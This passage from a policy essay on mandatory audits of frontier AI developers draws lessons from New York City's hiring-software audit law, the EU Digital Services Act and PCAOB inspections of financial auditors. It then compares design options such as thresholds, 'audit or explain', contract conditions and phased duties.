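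Cost is a good objection to requiring audits of every developer, but a weak one to requiring them only of the largest. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a basic audit at up to $600,000. That is 0.12% of annual revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold, but 12% for a start-up with $5 million in revenue.

The most difficult objection is that mandatory audits could make developers less candid. Anthropic gave METR a badly designed survey and admitted to flaws in its own experiments. If such admissions could have led to a fine, its lawyers might have wanted to read every answer first, or advised staff not to run the experiments. A law could address this by punishing developers for obstructing or misleading an auditor but not for reporting a problem. This would protect candour only up to a point, because if an auditor finds that a model is dangerous, the public will want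 someone to act, and a developer that expects this has a reason not to look too closely for dangers.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain software to score or select job applicants have had to have an independent auditor check it every year and publish a summary of the results by sex and race. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) called this the most developed audit mandate of the examples it examined. But the law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered.

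In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The researchers couldn't tell whether the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used such software or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, while others may have done an audit but not published the results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can measure how many employers comply but not how many don't.

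Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. The city kept no public register of audits. Some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one audit disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly.

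The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio of the two rates is 0.8, and US regulators generally treat anything lower as a sign of discrimination. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse ratios may also have chosen not to publish them, as the disclosure theory predicts. Missing data can also hide low ratios. If the software in this example also rejected 20 women who hadn't stated their sex, the true ratio would be 0.67.

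Employers had a financial reason to stay silent. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost far more. This supports the objection about candour, since a company may choose to pay a fine for not having an audit rather than give its opponents evidence.

The city's enforcement was also weak. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The responsible city agency had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

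The results in New York argue strongly against letting companies decide whether a mandate applies to them, since this makes it close to voluntary. They argue less strongly against a mandate for frontier developers, because there are far fewer of these and a regulator can identify most of them from their revenue and computing power. New York also made employers responsible for the audits, though they usually lease the software from another company. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has the access to the system and its training data that a proper audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. A frontier developer owns the model and the records, so a law can require it to hand them over.

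### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids some of these problems. It requires a yearly audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission publishes a list of these services, so anyone can see when one has no audit report.

The auditor is entitled to relevant data, access to the premises and answers to questions. It must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. The platform must publish the audit report but may remove confidential information from the public version. The Commission and a national regulator receive the full report. State officials in Illinois will have no right to the full text of AI audits.

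Platforms still choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors much the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors had under the old system. The Act is a useful model for rules on coverage, access and publication, but someone also has to check the auditors' work to establish whether their findings are accurate.

### Inspections of financial auditors

Financial auditing in the United States has such a check. Listed companies must have their accounts audited, and since Enron's collapse a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has inspected a sample of the audits. It must publish a report on every inspection. The PCAOB's most important measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The figures in the table come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit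 inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| All Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. A company's accounts may also be correct even if its auditor did too little work. Still, in a mature profession with detailed standards and legal penalties, auditors did too little work in about a quarter of the Big Four audits that inspectors chose in 2023. Across all firms, the PCAOB found this failure in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports an even higher rate for brokerage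 audits, with faults in 66% of those inspectors selected in 2025.

The Big Four's rapid improvement may show that inspection works. EY says its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives reasons for scepticism. Continuing the earlier trend would have brought the rate down to between 14% and 17%, not 8%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. Audit firms can also contest draft findings in private before the board publishes them.

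The article suggests that the regulator became more lenient, but admits that this is speculation. It puts the chance that the fall from 20% to 8% was random at 1 in 14,000, but that doesn't rule out that inspectors picked easier audits.

If audits really did improve, publishing inspection results may have helped make auditors more careful, and a regulator could do the same for AI auditors. If they didn't, the case shows that a government can weaken an audit mandate without repealing it. Because the PCAOB has to publish its inspection results every year, outsiders can question whether audits improved. An AI audit law without inspections would give them no comparable figures.

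### Designs between voluntary and universal

Legislators don't have to choose between leaving audits to developers and requiring them of everyone. The designs in the table can also be combined.

| Design | How a developer could still avoid scrutiny | Access the auditor would need | Publication rights the public would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty above a threshold | Stay just below it, or measure itself as below it | All the developer's models, including internal ones, and records of computing use | A list of the developers covered; the auditor's conclusion and the limits on its access |
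| "Audit or explain" | Publish a vague explanation | A legal minimum, so that a brief test of a chatbot doesn't count | The explanation; a right for evaluators to correct it |
| A condition of insurance or public contracts | Do without the insurance or the contract | The company's controls as well as the product it is selling | A summary for everyone, not just the insurer or the agency |
| A phased duty | Lobby to postpone the later stages | Documents and interviews first, then tests, then model internals | The conclusion from the first year, with more of the evidence later |

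A threshold addresses the objection about small firms, but lawmakers would have to choose what it measures. Capability is the most relevant measure, since a small company could build a dangerous model. But the developer usually measures capability first, and Anthropic's August estimate shows how much can depend on whether a company places itself just above or just below a threshold. Revenue and computing power are cruder measures but easier for outsiders to verify. A law could use them to decide which developers must generally be audited, and let a regulator add any other developer whose model showed a dangerous ability in independent tests.

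Under "audit or explain", a developer must either have an audit or state publicly why it didn't. That would have removed much of the uncertainty in New York, because an employer that considered itself exempt would have had to say so. Companies may copy each other's explanations, and many would say they could find no qualified evaluator. An evaluator that had offered its services to such a company should therefore be free to say so. This design costs little and suits medium-sized developers, but a company that doesn't mind looking bad can go without an audit indefinitely.

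Insurers and government buyers can reward developers for accepting an audit. In the example with five developers, if an audit costs 1.2, a contract worth 0.5 brings in developer 3, which now gets 2.3 by publishing and only 2 by staying silent. Developer 2 joins only if the contract is worth more than 0.7, and developer 1 only if it is worth more than 1.2, the full cost of the audit. Contracts therefore work better for attracting middling developers than the worst ones. A government buyer also needs to examine more than the product it is buying, because a developer could sell it a carefully audited chatbot while running a much riskier model internally.

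Phasing in mandatory audits is the best way to deal with the shortage of auditors and standards. In the first stage, auditors could check whether the largest developers followed their own frameworks, and only obstruction or false statements would carry a penalty. In the second, auditors would run their own tests and officials would receive the full report. Auditors could wait to judge whether the safeguards are adequate until there is a standard that different auditors apply in roughly the same way.

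If mandatory audits are phased in, the risks may grow faster than the requirements, and developers will have reasons to ask for more time at every stage. Legislators could write the dates into the law, so that each stage begins on schedule unless they vote to stop it. Auditors should have the right to publish from the first year. They can already state what they concluded and what they were not allowed to see, and readers most need to know those limits when access is narrowest.
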